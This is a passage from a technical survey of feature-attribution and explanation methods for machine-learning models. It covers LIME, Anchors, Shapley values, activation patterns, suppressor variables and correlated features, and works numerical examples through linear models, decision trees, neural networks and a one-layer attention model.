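For a single input, fixing a feature can lower the probability, as features 2 and 5 did above, because its value may point to the wrong class. Bassan and colleagues prove that the global average never falls when a feature is added to the set.

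Removing features one at a time therefore always leads to a subset-minimal global set. For decision trees with independent features, this takes polynomial time, whereas finding a subset-minimal set for a single input is NP-hard. If the distribution is a fixed dataset, finding a subset-minimal global set takes polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time, including linear models and neural networks. Bassan and colleagues also prove that, on a fixed dataset with independent features, a greedy method finds a global set whose size is within a constant factor of the smallest. For a single input to a neural network or tree ensemble, they prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any bounded factor unless P = NP.

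When the guarantee must hold with certainty, a global set for a linear model is instead harder to find than a local one. Bassan and colleagues leave sharper results on probabilistic global sets for linear models to future work.

The result for datasets has a practical weakness. The definition estimates the probability for a set of features from only the rows that match the input on those features. If a column such as an account number differs in every row, each row matches only itself, so the account number alone gets a probability of 1 even if the model ignores it.

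### Short weighted sums with a probabilistic guarantee

Koriche and colleagues attach a probabilistic guarantee to a short weighted sum, extending work from the 2025 paper *Probabilistic Explanations for Regression Models*. They code each yes/no feature as +1 or −1 and scale the model's output f(x) to lie between −1 and 1. An explanation is a list of weights w with at most k nonzero entries. It must also be anchored, meaning w·x equals f(x) exactly.

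They measure two errors over random inputs z near x:

- The relevance error is the average of (f(z) − f(x))²/4 over inputs with w·z = w·x. For a classifier, it is the probability that the class changes although the weighted sum stays the same.
- The fidelity error is the average of (w·z − f(z))²/4 over all the random inputs. Like LIME's objective, it measures how well a linear function fits the model.

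The parameter σ controls how close the random inputs are to the original. Each feature keeps its value with probability 1/(1 + e^(−σ)), so on average half the features flip at σ = 0 and about 27% flip at σ = 1. Because every feature is equally likely to flip, ranking features by contribution score remains optimal for plain rules on a linear classifier. For the five-feature input at σ = 1, fixing feature 1 keeps the class with probability 0.64, adding feature 3 raises this to 0.86, and adding feature 4 raises it to 1.

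Minimising the relevance error is NP^PP-hard for neural networks, so Koriche and colleagues minimise the fidelity error and prove that

relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))^k · fidelity error.

The proof uses the inputs with the same weighted sum as x. Anchoring makes w·z equal to f(x) on these inputs, so the two errors measure the same thing there. These inputs make up at least a fraction (1 + e^(−σ))^(−k) of all random inputs, because the sum cannot change if all k features keep their values. In the worst case, the whole fidelity error comes from these inputs.

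For five features, the factor is 32 at σ = 0, 4.8 at σ = 1, 1.9 at σ = 2 and 1.3 at σ = 3. The bound is useful only if the fidelity error is small. In one experiment, on the Nomao dataset at σ = 1, the fidelity error was 0.227, which gives a bound of 1.09. This is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. The measured relevance error was 0.225. The bound also works in only one direction, since an explanation with a low relevance error can have a high fidelity error.

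Such a sum can stay the same when its features change only if some contributions cancel exactly, such as +0.05 and −0.05. Weights fitted to data almost never cancel this way, so the sum stays the same only when every feature in it does. The relevance error therefore equals that of the plain rule that fixes those features. The weights add information about size and direction but do not change the guarantee.

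### Comparison with LIME

Koriche and colleagues tested two ways of minimising the fidelity error. The first, an exact solver, proved its answer optimal within two minutes on every input with at most 69 yes/no features, but on only 2 of 60 inputs with 149 or more features. The second, an approximate method called iterative hard thresholding, alternates gradient steps with a projection that keeps at most k weights and restores anchoring. It took at most 0.14 seconds, and its fidelity errors were within 6% of the solver's.

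They compared both methods with LIME on neural networks trained on 16 tabular datasets. For each dataset, they explained ten inputs, using at most five nonzero weights, 5,000 random inputs and σ = 1. LIME's explanations did not match the model's output at the explained input in any of the 160 cases. LIME often had the lower fidelity error but did worse on relevance. Its fidelity error can be lower because it does not have to satisfy the anchoring condition. The table shows the relevance errors for three of the eight classification datasets.

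| Dataset | Exact solver | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Credit Approval | 0.007 | 0.043 |
| Adult | 0.094 | 0.136 |
| Nomao | 0.225 | 0.405 |

LIME's relevance error was higher than the exact solver's on 15 datasets and equal on one, with a median ratio of 1.3. The errors varied widely among the ten inputs of each dataset, so the gap on any one dataset is uncertain, but the consistent direction is convincing. On the four datasets where the researchers varied the sample size, more data didn't help LIME, and their methods had lower relevance errors with 100 random inputs than LIME had with 100,000.

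Koriche and colleagues attribute the difference to anchoring. But if weights almost never cancel, the relevance error depends only on which features an explanation includes, so anchoring must help by changing the selected features.

Changing the fifth weight of the five-feature model to −4 and its intercept to −2 gives contribution scores of 5, −1, 3, 2 and −4. Fixing feature 1 alone keeps the class with a probability of 0.69 under coin flips. Feature 5 has the second largest score in absolute size, but it counts against the decision, so fixing it too lowers the probability to 0.375. Fixing feature 3 instead raises it to 0.875. A short list of the largest attributions may therefore describe the model's main influences accurately and still be a poor guide to which features preserve the decision.

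## Linear models with correlated features

An explanation can describe a linear model exactly and still mislead people who use it to learn about the data behind the model. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 150 business papers that explained a model with SHAP or LIME, and found that 42% of them drew conclusions about the data from the explanations, for instance about what makes hotel guests satisfied.

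Conclusions drawn from a linear model's weights are especially risky when features are correlated. The model may give a large weight to a feature that is unrelated to the target, or divide the weight arbitrarily between near-identical features.

### A feature that only cancels noise

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, describe a disease with a blood marker whose normal level differs between the sexes, although the disease is equally common in both. Suppose the marker reading is x_1 = y + x_2, where y is 1 for ill patients and x_2 is 1 for women. Half the patients are ill and half are women, independently of each other.

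A marker reading of 1 can come from an ill man or a healthy woman. The model x_1 − x_2 subtracts the effect of sex and predicts the disease without error. It gives sex a weight of −1, as large in magnitude as the marker's, although sex alone does not predict the disease. Sex is a suppressor variable that cancels noise in the marker, so a doctor who concluded from its weight that women are less prone to the disease would be wrong.

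Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give an example in which the patient ignores instructions and eats breakfast before a diabetes test. They assume that the glucose reading is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 10. If 15% of patients have diabetes, the best possible model is a logistic regression with the log-odds

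0.4 · glucose − 0.16 · carbohydrate − 43.7.

Among patients with the same glucose reading, the log-odds of diabetes are 1.6 lower for every additional 10 grams of carbohydrate eaten at breakfast, because a larger breakfast explains more of a high reading. This does not mean that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

*Feature salience* (2026) points out that feature attributions alone cannot show whether a model uses a feature as a suppressor or as a shortcut. The marker model might have used sex as a shortcut, because ill patients in the training data happened to be men. The difference matters to an auditor because removing a shortcut may improve a model on new patients, while removing a suppressor makes it worse.

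### Which methods give the suppressor zero

In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) worked out what common explanation methods return in a slightly more general problem. The target z is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The first feature is z plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation s_1, and the second is only Gaussian noise, with standard deviation s_2. The two noise terms have correlation c.

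The best classifier is linear, with the weights

w_1 = α and w_2 = −αk, where k = c · s_1/s_2,

and α scales the weights to length 1. The product k·x_2 is the best guess at the noise in x_1 that x_2 allows, and the model subtracts it. With c = 0.8 and noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5, the weights are 0.70 and −0.71, so the suppressor has slightly more weight than the feature that contains the signal.

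| Method | Attribution of the suppressor |
|---|---|
| Gradient | −αk |
| LIME without bins | approximately proportional to −αk |
| Integrated gradients with reference x′ | −αk (x_2 − x′_2) |
| Shapley values, independent sampling | −αk x_2 |
| Shapley values, conditional sampling | (αk/2) · (E[x_2 given x_1] − x_2) |
| Pixel flipping | α²c²s_1² |
| Permutation importance | 2α²c²s_1² |
| Activation pattern | 0 |
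| M-plot | 0 |
| FIRM | 0 |
| PatternAttribution | 0 |

(For integrated gradients, Wilming and colleagues print a formula with squared inputs, which is wrong for a linear model. Their conclusion that the suppressor gets a nonzero value still holds, unless x_2 equals its reference.)

Pixel flipping measures how much the squared error rises when a feature's weight is set to 0, and permutation importance measures how much it rises when the feature's values are shuffled. With the numbers above, permutation importance is 1.91 for the informative feature and 0.51 for the suppressor. Researchers often use such tests to measure faithfulness, so an explanation that gave the suppressor zero importance would score lower on them.

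The methods in the last four rows all use the relation between the suppressor x_2 and the model's output. An M-plot shows the average output at each value of a feature, and FIRM is the standard deviation of that average. After the model subtracts k·x_2, the remaining noise in its output is independent of x_2, so the average output is the same at every value of x_2 and both methods return zero. The other methods measure the effect of x_2 when x_1 is held fixed or already known, and that effect is not zero.

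Counterfactual explanations, which give the smallest change to the input that would alter the decision, also involve the suppressor, because the nearest point on the decision boundary differs from the input in both features.

### A test on small images

Wilming and colleagues used the same idea in a simulation with images of 8 by 8 pixels. A signal that depended on the class appeared in the upper and lower left corners. A distractor unrelated to the class appeared in the upper left and upper right corners, and correlated noise covered the whole image. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths, from 0% to 8% of the mixture. Logistic regressions trained on 800 images per dataset were almost perfectly accurate at the highest strength.

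They scored each method by the chance that it gives a random signal pixel more importance than a random non-signal pixel, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. The activation pattern, FIRM, PatternNet and PatternAttribution approached 1 at the highest signal strength. LIME and two permutation methods levelled off at about 0.6, and Anchors also did badly. SHAP and LRP scored in between, even though they ran SHAP in a mode that accounts for correlations. Some methods gave the upper right corner, which contained only the distractor, more importance than the lower left corner, which contained only the signal.

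The simulation measures how far wrong a reader would go by assuming that the explanation shows where the signal is. The test counts a pixel as important only if it is statistically related to the class, so a method that reported the weights perfectly would lose points for every suppressor. The scores therefore do not show that LIME or SHAP misreported the models.

### The activation pattern

The best-known remedy comes from Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. A brain-computer interface only needs to decode a patient's intention accurately, so it can use whichever weights do this best. A surgeon deciding where to cut needs to know which places in the brain produce the signal, and the weights can be dangerously misleading for this purpose. In one of their examples, the best classifier gives the first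 channel a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 2, although only the first differs between the two conditions.

Their solution is to reverse the model. A classifier computes a score f(x) from the features, whereas a forward model describes how the features arise from the score:

x_j = a_j · f(x) + remainder.

If the remainder is uncorrelated with the score, only one value of a_j is possible. Multiplying both sides by the score and averaging, with all variables centred at 0, gives

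a_j = Cov(x_j, f(x)) / Var(f(x)).

Together, these numbers form the activation pattern. In the marker example, f(x) equals y, so the pattern is 1 for the marker and 0 for sex. In the brain example, the pattern is proportional to (1, 0). The weights are proportional to the pattern only if the features are uncorrelated and have equal variances.

The pattern describes the data more than the model. Haufe and colleagues note that for ordinary least squares, replacing the model's output with the target gives the same pattern up to scale. A researcher could therefore compute it from each feature's covariance with the target, without fitting a model.

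It also lacks the dummy property. Suppose a second model predicts the disease from the marker alone, with weights (1, 0). Its activation pattern is (1, 0.5), so sex gets 0.5 even though this model ignores it, compared with 0 in the first model, which uses it. These values are sensible as a description of the scores, since the marker-only model gives women higher scores on average, while the model that uses sex gives both groups the same average score. But they would mislead someone who wants to know which features a model uses.

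Two further limits concern individual predictions and interactions. There is one pattern for the whole model, so it does not explain a particular patient's result. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, address this by fitting a linear surrogate near one input, as LIME does, and converting its weights into a pattern. And a feature may be informative only in combination with another. If x_1 and x_2 are each −1 or 1 by a fair coin flip and the target is their product, neither feature alone reveals anything about it. (Martin and Haufe use this example with features coded 0 and 1, where it fails, because a feature of 0 then settles the product.)

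### Two copies of one feature

Suppose a lender records each applicant's income twice, once from the applicant and once from the employer, and the two figures always agree. After centring and scaling, x_1 = x_2. Models with weights (2, 0), (1, 1), (0, 2) and even (100, −98) then give every applicant the same score.

For an applicant with x_1 = x_2 = 1, the Shapley values with independent sampling are (2, 0), (1, 1), (0, 2) and (100, −98). Each explanation is exactly right about its model. The models' outputs would differ only if the two figures disagreed. For example, if the employer's figure were missing and the software entered 0, the first model would still add 2 points and the third would add none.

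The lender's weights depend on the training method. A ridge penalty, which sums the squared weights, selects (1, 1). A lasso penalty, which sums their absolute values, is 2 for each of the first three models, so the choice among them depends on the software. An explanation that credits only the applicant's own figure may therefore reflect a detail of the optimiser.

Features that are highly correlated but not identical cause a milder version of the problem. In least-squares regression with two features of equal variance and correlation ρ, the random error in the difference between their weights is 1/√(1 − ρ) times as large as for independent features, which is ten times at ρ = 0.99. The sum of the weights remains well determined, so the regression can estimate the pair's combined effect well but not each feature's share of it.

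### Why no ranking suits every model

*The Attribution Impossibility* turns this observation into a theorem about rankings of features by overall importance. It uses three definitions:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it places feature j above feature k whenever j has the larger attribution in that model.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
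- It is complete if it decides every pair, without ties.

The theorem assumes that for two correlated features j and k, training can produce one model in which j has the larger attribution and another in which k does. The paper calls this the Rashomon property. Under that assumption, no ranking has all three qualities.

The proof is by contradiction. A complete ranking must place one of the two features, say j, above the other, k. If the ranking is stable, it places j above k for every model. But k has the larger attribution in one of the models, so a ranking faithful to that model must place k above j.

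This adds little to the income example, where the models (2, 0) and (0, 2) rank the features in opposite orders, so obviously no single list can agree with both. The theorem also does not prevent a lender from ranking the features faithfully for the one model it uses.

The more useful part of the paper explains when such pairs of models exist. They exist if exchanging two columns leaves the data distribution unchanged and the model class allows the same exchange. Swapping the two features' roles in any model that gives them unequal attributions then produces an equally accurate model with the attributions reversed. This result covers features that are similar without being copies, and it does not depend on the type of model.

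The argument does not depend on the correlation, however. Two independent features with equal true effects can also change places when a lender retrains on a new sample. Correlation makes the swings larger. The theorem also does not apply if training always returns the same model, an exception stated in the paper. Ridge regression on a fixed dataset is one such case, and it gives the two income columns equal weights.

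The paper recommends training at least 25 models independently and averaging their attributions, at which point rankings flip less than 1% of the time. In the income example, equal numbers of (2, 0) and (0, 2) models average to (1, 1). The method gives up completeness by reporting a tie, but this is a small loss, since nothing in the data could break the tie.

Averaging also makes the explanation unfaithful to the model in use. If the lender runs the (2, 0) model, the averaged explanation assigns half the credit to a column that the model doesn't use. For linear models, the lender can fix this by switching to a model with the average weights. Shapley values with independent sampling are proportional to the weights, so this model's attributions equal the averaged attributions, and the explanation is both stable and faithful.

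### Conditional Shapley values

The Shapley values in the income example use independent sampling, also called marginal or interventional, which ignores any link between the known features and the missing ones. Conditional or observational sampling draws the missing features from cases that match the known ones, so the worth of a coalition is

v(S) = E[f(X) given X_S = x_S].

For an ill man with a marker reading of 1, the model's output is 1, and its average over all patients is 0.5. If we learn the reading first, the expected output stays at 0.5, because half the patients with that reading are ill. Learning that the patient is a man then raises it to 1. If we learn his sex first, the expected output also stays at 0.5, and the reading then raises it to 1. Each feature adds 0.5 in one order and nothing in the other, so each gets the average, 0.25.

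| Patient | Reading | Independent sampling (marker, sex) | Conditional sampling (marker, sex) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy man | 0 | (−1, 0.5) | (−0.5, 0) |
| Ill man | 1 | (0, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| Healthy woman | 1 | (0, −0.5) | (−0.25, −0.25) |
| Ill woman | 2 | (1, −0.5) | (0.5, 0) |

Independent sampling attributes the ill man's diagnosis entirely to his sex, because his reading equals the average. Conditional sampling gives sex no credit when the reading alone determines the diagnosis, as readings of 0 and 2 do. But it still gives credit to sex, the suppressor, when the reading is 1, so it does not restrict credit to features associated with the disease.

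In the income example, conditional sampling solves the problem of the arbitrary split. Each column determines the other, so knowing either one raises the expected score from 0 to 2. Each column therefore gets a value of 1, whichever of the models the lender uses. The values depend only on the model's outputs for applicants who can occur, and all the models give the same outputs for those applicants.

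The agreement is only partial when the features are not exact copies. For two Gaussian features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, the conditional Shapley value of the first is

φ_1 = w_1 x_1 + (ρ/2) · (w_2 x_1 − w_1 x_2),

and the second gets the rest of the score. At ρ = 0.9 and x_1 = x_2 = 1, the model (2, 0) has the values (1.1, 0.9) and the model (0, 2) has (0.9, 1.1). The gap has shrunk from 2 to 0.2, but the order still reverses. *The Attribution Impossibility* reaches the same conclusion, that conditional Shapley values do not escape the theorem when the two features have equal causal effects.

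Conditional values are also harder to compute, because they require the full dependence structure of the features, and a feature's contribution now depends on which features were added before it. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) derives a method for linear models with Gaussian features that does the exponential-time computation once and then explains each input quickly. For a model with 1,000 genes, that one-time computation took six hours on a laptop, even when approximated by sampling.

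### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers have disagreed about the two versions since at least 2019. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, favour independent sampling. Their main objection to conditional sampling, which Sundararajan and Najmi share, is that it can give credit to a feature the model never uses, which violates the dummy property. Chen and colleagues show this with a linear model of five-year mortality, trained on age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference from a US health survey. Conditional sampling gave credit to body mass index, which was not an input, because it correlates with the inputs.

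Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) defend the conditional version in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*. They warn that assuming independence can give very wrong explanations even for a simple linear model. Sampling features independently evaluates the model on combinations that never occur, such as an applicant whose self-reported income is twice what their employer reports.

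This objection is serious for a neural network because nobody knows how the network behaves on impossible inputs, but a linear score's behavior on them is clear from its formula. The remaining objection is that the explanation may concern differences that no real applicant will encounter, like the difference between (2, 0) and (0, 2).

Chen and colleagues argue that the right version of Shapley values depends on the purpose, and they tested two cases. In the first, they trained a logistic regression to predict default on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They then reset up to ten of each applicant's features to their average values, in the order the explanation suggested. The predicted risk fell much further when the explanation used independent sampling. This result was close to guaranteed, because resetting a feature to its average changes the log-odds by exactly its independent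 Shapley value. But a rejected applicant wants to know how this particular model would respond, and the test does measure that.

In the second case, which was about discovery, they used real gene activity from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, then fitted a lasso model. Ranking the genes by conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 than ranking by independent Shapley values. A lasso tends to pick one gene from a correlated group, and conditional sampling spreads credit to the others.

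A simpler approach is to fit an elastic net, which combines the lasso and ridge penalties and spreads the weight among correlated genes during training. Independent Shapley values of that model recovered about as many true genes, and fitting it took seconds.

Conditional values might also help detect proxies. If a lender removes a protected characteristic from its model, independent sampling will always give that characteristic a value of zero. Conditional sampling can show that the model still tracks it through other columns, although Chen and colleagues note that a plain correlation analysis can do this too.

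In practice, people mostly use the model-focused version by default. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used implementation, sample from the marginal distribution unless the user chooses otherwise. It also reports that the packages it reviewed for conditional importances do not provide confidence intervals with established coverage. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest clarity rating to a variant that draws each missing feature separately. For a linear score, that variant gives the same values as ordinary independent sampling, since both depend only on the feature means.

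Neither version shows what would happen if someone changed a feature in the world. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) replaces conditioning with intervention, so that setting a feature changes only the features it causes. For a linear model with two correlated features, the result depends on where the correlation comes from. If both features have a common cause, the values are the same as if the features were independent. If x_1 causes x_2, then x_1 gets credit for its influence through x_2, but x_2 gets no credit for the influence of x_1. For example, suppose x_2 is an exact copy of x_1 and both are 1. With weights (0, 2), x_1 gets a value of 1, while with weights (2, 0), x_2 gets a value of 0.

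Martin and Haufe use intervention to remove the suppressor effect and explain the disease itself instead of the model's output. They measure how much information a feature gives about the target when someone sets the other features by hand. If a doctor could set the glucose level directly, breakfast would give no information about diabetes, so carbohydrate gets a value of exactly 0. But the user must supply a causal diagram, which in general cannot be recovered from observational data alone.

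The modeller can sometimes avoid choosing between the two versions of the Shapley value by changing the features. Chen and colleagues suggest rewriting a model in terms of independent underlying factors, for which the two versions agree. In the marker example, the modeller could replace the two columns with one, the reading minus the normal level for the patient's sex. The predictions would stay the same, and the adjusted marker would get all the credit.

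## What the linear results predict for trees and neural networks

The theorems about linear models matter in practice mainly if they also predict how the methods behave on models too complex to interpret directly. The usual argument that they do is that a smooth function is approximately linear close to any point, so a method that explains linear models correctly should also explain a neural network correctly near one input. This argument is valid only for perturbations much smaller than those LIME and Anchors use by default.

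### How far a linear approximation reaches

Let f be the model's output, ∇f its gradient, and M a bound on how fast the gradient changes per unit of distance. For a copy z at distance r from the input x, Taylor's theorem gives

f(z) = f(x) + ∇f(x) · (z − x) + error, where |error| ≤ M r²/2.

Without the error, this is a linear function with the gradient as its weights. At distance r, the linear part can change the output by at most r times the length of the gradient. The error is therefore small compared with this change only if r is much smaller than 2|∇f(x)|/M.

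In the five-feature model, the slope of the probability with respect to the score is 0.197 at a score of 1, and M is 0.096, so the linear approximation is guaranteed to be close only when the score changes by much less than 4 points. If the score falls by 0.5, the linear approximation predicts a drop in probability of 0.098, and the actual drop is 0.109. Flipping feature 1 lowers the score by 5 points, which is why gradient times input gave that feature 0.98 and occlusion only 0.71. A yes/no feature cannot change by less than a full flip, so the guarantee may never apply to it.

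A network of ReLU units, which output either 0 or their input, computes a function made of flat pieces joined at edges. The linear approximation has no error within a piece, but the gradient can jump at an edge, so no finite M holds across a region where it does. A decision tree has a gradient of 0 almost everywhere, so its linear approximation there is a constant.

A user who does not know M cannot tell how far the gradient is valid. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) generalizes this point. With weak or no assumptions about the model, the user learns nothing new about it from common explanation methods, but these methods become informative if the user may assume that the model is simple or robust.

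### How widely LIME and Anchors perturb

With ten features and four bins per feature, each of tabular LIME's copies has on average 7.5 features outside the input's bins, and only about one copy in a million stays inside all ten. A default run of 5,000 copies therefore almost never contains such a copy. Anchors removes words by coin flip, about 65 of them from a typical Yelp review.

The width matters because an explanation that fits one neighbourhood can fail in another. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) proves that for any explanation that is accurate on one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its largest error is at least the distance between the model and the best surrogate of the same kind. The proof constructs this second neighbourhood by sampling along the line towards the input where the explanation is most wrong. When the model and the surrogate are both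 linear, that distance is 0, so the lower bound on the error is trivial.

### LIME without bins and the gradient

The calculus argument works best for Continuous LIME, a version of LIME that Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) analyze in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*. Like the version of GLIME without bins, it draws normally distributed copies around the input. Here the standard deviation is σ in every feature, all copies have equal weight, and the regression has no penalty. They prove that as the number of copies grows, the coefficients approach the output of SmoothGrad, which is the average gradient over the same distribution.

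The least-squares coefficient for feature j is the covariance between that feature and the output, divided by σ². By Stein's lemma, a standard result about normal distributions, this ratio equals the average partial derivative.

The theorem is stated for any function, but it requires one without jumps. For a model that outputs 1 for positive x and 0 otherwise, explained at x = 0 with σ = 1, SmoothGrad returns 0 because the gradient is 0 everywhere except at the jump, while Continuous LIME returns 0.40. The equivalence between the two methods therefore covers ReLU networks but not trees.

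The average gradient differs from the gradient at the input by at most Mσ√d for d features. The difference is often much smaller, because the copies lie symmetrically around the input. If f is quadratic, its gradient changes at a constant rate, so the changes on opposite sides of the input cancel and Continuous LIME returns the exact gradient. For x_1 · x_2 at the input (1, 1), it gives both features a coefficient of 1. Deleting features by fair coin flips instead moves the copies in only one direction, so the fitted coefficients are 1/2.

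A wider distribution also makes the explanation more stable when the input changes. Agarwal and colleagues give G/(2σ) as an upper bound on how much the explanation changes per unit of distance between two inputs, where G is the gradient's maximum length. This bound is slightly too small, because for the function |x|, where G is 1, SmoothGrad changes at a rate of 0.8/σ at x = 0. The bound 0.8G/σ holds in general. The choice of σ is therefore a tradeoff between stability and closeness to the gradient.

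Agarwal and colleagues tested the equivalence on small two-layer networks trained on simulated data, company bankruptcies and online shopping sessions. The two methods agreed closely with about 100 copies, far fewer than the theory requires. But they set σ to 1 on features with a standard deviation of about 1, so the copies spread about as widely as the data. The experiment confirms that the two methods agree with each other, but it doesn't show that they agree with the gradient at the input.

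### Anchors on feed-forward networks

For a linear text classifier, Anchors tends to select words in order of their weight times their inverse document frequency. Lopardo and colleagues replaced the weights with a network's partial derivatives at the review and tested whether the order still held. They trained networks of 3, 10 and 20 layers on each of the three review collections, reaching accuracies around 90%, and measured the overlap as they had for logistic regression. The table shows the average Jaccard similarity.

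| Network | Predictions | Restaurants | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers | All positive | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| | Probability below 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| | Probability below 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| 10 layers | All positive | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| | Probability below 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| | Probability below 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| 20 layers | All positive | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
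| | Probability below 0.85 | – | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| | Probability below 0.75 | – | – | 0.74 |

(A dash means the paper gives no figure.) As with logistic regression, overlap is usually higher for less confident predictions. Lopardo and colleagues again attribute the lower overlap on confident predictions to ties among many short valid rules. They also expected the networks' greater confidence to lower the overlap. But on all positive Yelp and IMDB reviews, the networks score between 0.45 and 0.63, compared with 0.35 and 0.32 for logistic regression. The networks' curvature therefore does not seem to be the main obstacle to the prediction from the linear results.

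This success is surprising, given that Anchors deletes half the words. One possible reason is that these networks behave roughly like an increasing function of a single weighted sum. The gradient then points in the same direction everywhere, however curved the function is, and Anchors depends only on which side of the threshold the output falls. This is plausible for sentiment classification from TF-IDF values, which ignore word order.

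Lopardo and colleagues conjecture that a first-order approximation predicts the output of Anchors for any differentiable classifier, which would let one gradient computation replace Anchors' search. This is false in general. Suppose a network scores a review as min(x_1 + x_2, 1) + 0.3x_3 − 0.5, where each x marks the presence of a word and all three words are present. The first two words are redundant because their sum exceeds the cap of 1, so their partial derivatives are 0 and the gradient ranks the third word first. But the score is positive exactly when word 1 or word 2 is present. Fixing either one gives a precision of 1, while fixing the third gives only 3/4, so Anchors picks word 1 or word 2. The conjecture may still be a good rule of thumb for networks without much redundancy of this kind.

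The experiment also barely distinguishes this ranking from gradient times input, which Lopardo and colleagues say they would intuitively have expected to matter. The two differ only in how they treat repeated words, and few words repeat in an 11-word restaurant review.

### LIME on decision trees

The calculus argument does not help with trees, but Garreau and von Luxburg derived LIME's coefficients for them directly. As with a linear score, the coefficient for feature j approaches the weighted average output of the copies inside the input's bin minus the weighted average output of those outside it. For a tree, each average is a sum over leaves.

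Consider a leaf that lies within one bin on every feature. Let V be the value it returns, I the share of the copies drawn in its box of bins that land in the leaf, and m the number of features on which its bin differs from the input's. With p bins, d features and bandwidth ν, let a = e^(−1/(2ν²)) and q = 1 + (p − 1)a. If the leaf shares the input's bin on feature j, it adds

V · I · a^m / q^(d−1)

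to the coefficient. Otherwise it subtracts

V · I · a^(m−1) / ((p − 1) · q^(d−1)).

A leaf that spans several bins counts as several leaves. In experiments with depth-3 trees, the formula matched the output of the default software.

The formula has an awkward consequence. Suppose a tree returns 1 if both of its features are above 5 and 0 otherwise, and the data are uniform on [−10, 10], with four bins per feature and the default bandwidth.

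| Input | Tree's output | Coefficient 1 | Coefficient 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 7) | 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| (7, −7) | 0 | 0.23 | −0.11 |
| (−7, −7) | 0 | −0.08 | −0.08 |

At (7, −7), the tree's output stays at 0 unless the second feature rises by 12, yet the first feature gets an attribution of 0.23, nearly three-quarters of what it gets where the tree returns 1. The attribution is this large because the input's value for the first feature is in the range covered by the distant region where the tree returns 1. Garreau and von Luxburg found the same artefact with a tree fitted to a single-bump function and with Gaussian kernels, and they consider it undesirable.

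They expect such alignments to be rarer with many features. But how often they occur depends on the number of features a leaf uses, which is at most three in a depth-3 tree. If the data had eight more features that the tree above did not use, the default bandwidth would grow, and the first feature's coefficient at (7, −7) would be 94% of its value at (7, 7).

The artefact arises partly because LIME compares the input with the whole range of the data. SHAP does the same, and with independent features its values at (7, −7) are 0.09 and −0.16. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest weights that depend on actual distances, which would make LIME more local.

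LIME also cannot detect a split inside a bin. If a tree returns 1 when a feature exceeds 7 and 0 otherwise, the inputs 6 and 8 both fall in the bin from 5 to 10, and both get a coefficient of about 0.65. The explanation for the input 6 is therefore strongly positive, even though the tree returns 0.

### A one-layer attention model

Most language models are transformers, whose attention layers set how much each word, or token, counts towards the output. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) derives explanations for a single attention layer that classifies text. The layer has several heads, and its score is their average.

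For each token t, a head computes a match score a_t and a value u_t, measured in points. The attention weight α_t is e^(a_t) divided by the sum of these exponentials over all positions in the window, including empty ones. The head's output is m = Σ α_t u_t. Deleting one word changes the attention on all the others, so m is not a linear score, even though it is written as a weighted sum.

People often present the attention weights themselves as an explanation, averaged over the heads or with the maximum taken. They are never negative, so they cannot show that a word counts against the decision, and they ignore the values. The gradient includes both. Multiplying it by the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token, gives for one head

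α_t · (u_t + a_t (u_t − m)).

For LIME, the paper derives approximately

1.5 · (α_t u_t − α′_t u′_t),

where α′_t and u′_t are the attention and value that the replacement token "UNK" would have in the same position. A word therefore gets little credit if the model treats it like an unknown word.

This last formula needs two corrections. Suppose every token, including "UNK", has the value 1. The output is then always 1, so every LIME coefficient is 0, yet the formula gives a positive coefficient to any word that gets more attention than "UNK" would. The proof drops the effect of a deletion on the other words' attention, although this effect is as large as the terms it keeps. The factor 1.5 is also too high. The derivation assumes a window much longer than the document, which makes the score nearly a sum of one term per word, and least squares returns such terms without enlarging them. (The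 proof treats every number of deletions as equally likely even when a given word survives.) With both corrections, the coefficient for one head is approximately

α_t (u_t − m) − α′_t (u′_t − m).

Suppose a head reads a window of 100 positions. The word "the" has a match score of 2 and a value of 0, "dull" has a match score of 1 and a value of −1, and every other position, such as "UNK", has 0 for both.

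| Word | Attention weight | Gradient times input | LIME, corrected formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.068 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| dull | 0.025 | −0.050 | −0.025 |

The attention weights rank "the" highest, although it adds no points to the score. According to both the gradient and LIME, "dull" lowers the score, but their estimates differ by a factor of two because the gradient describes the effect of a small change to the word's embedding, while LIME describes the effect of removing the word.

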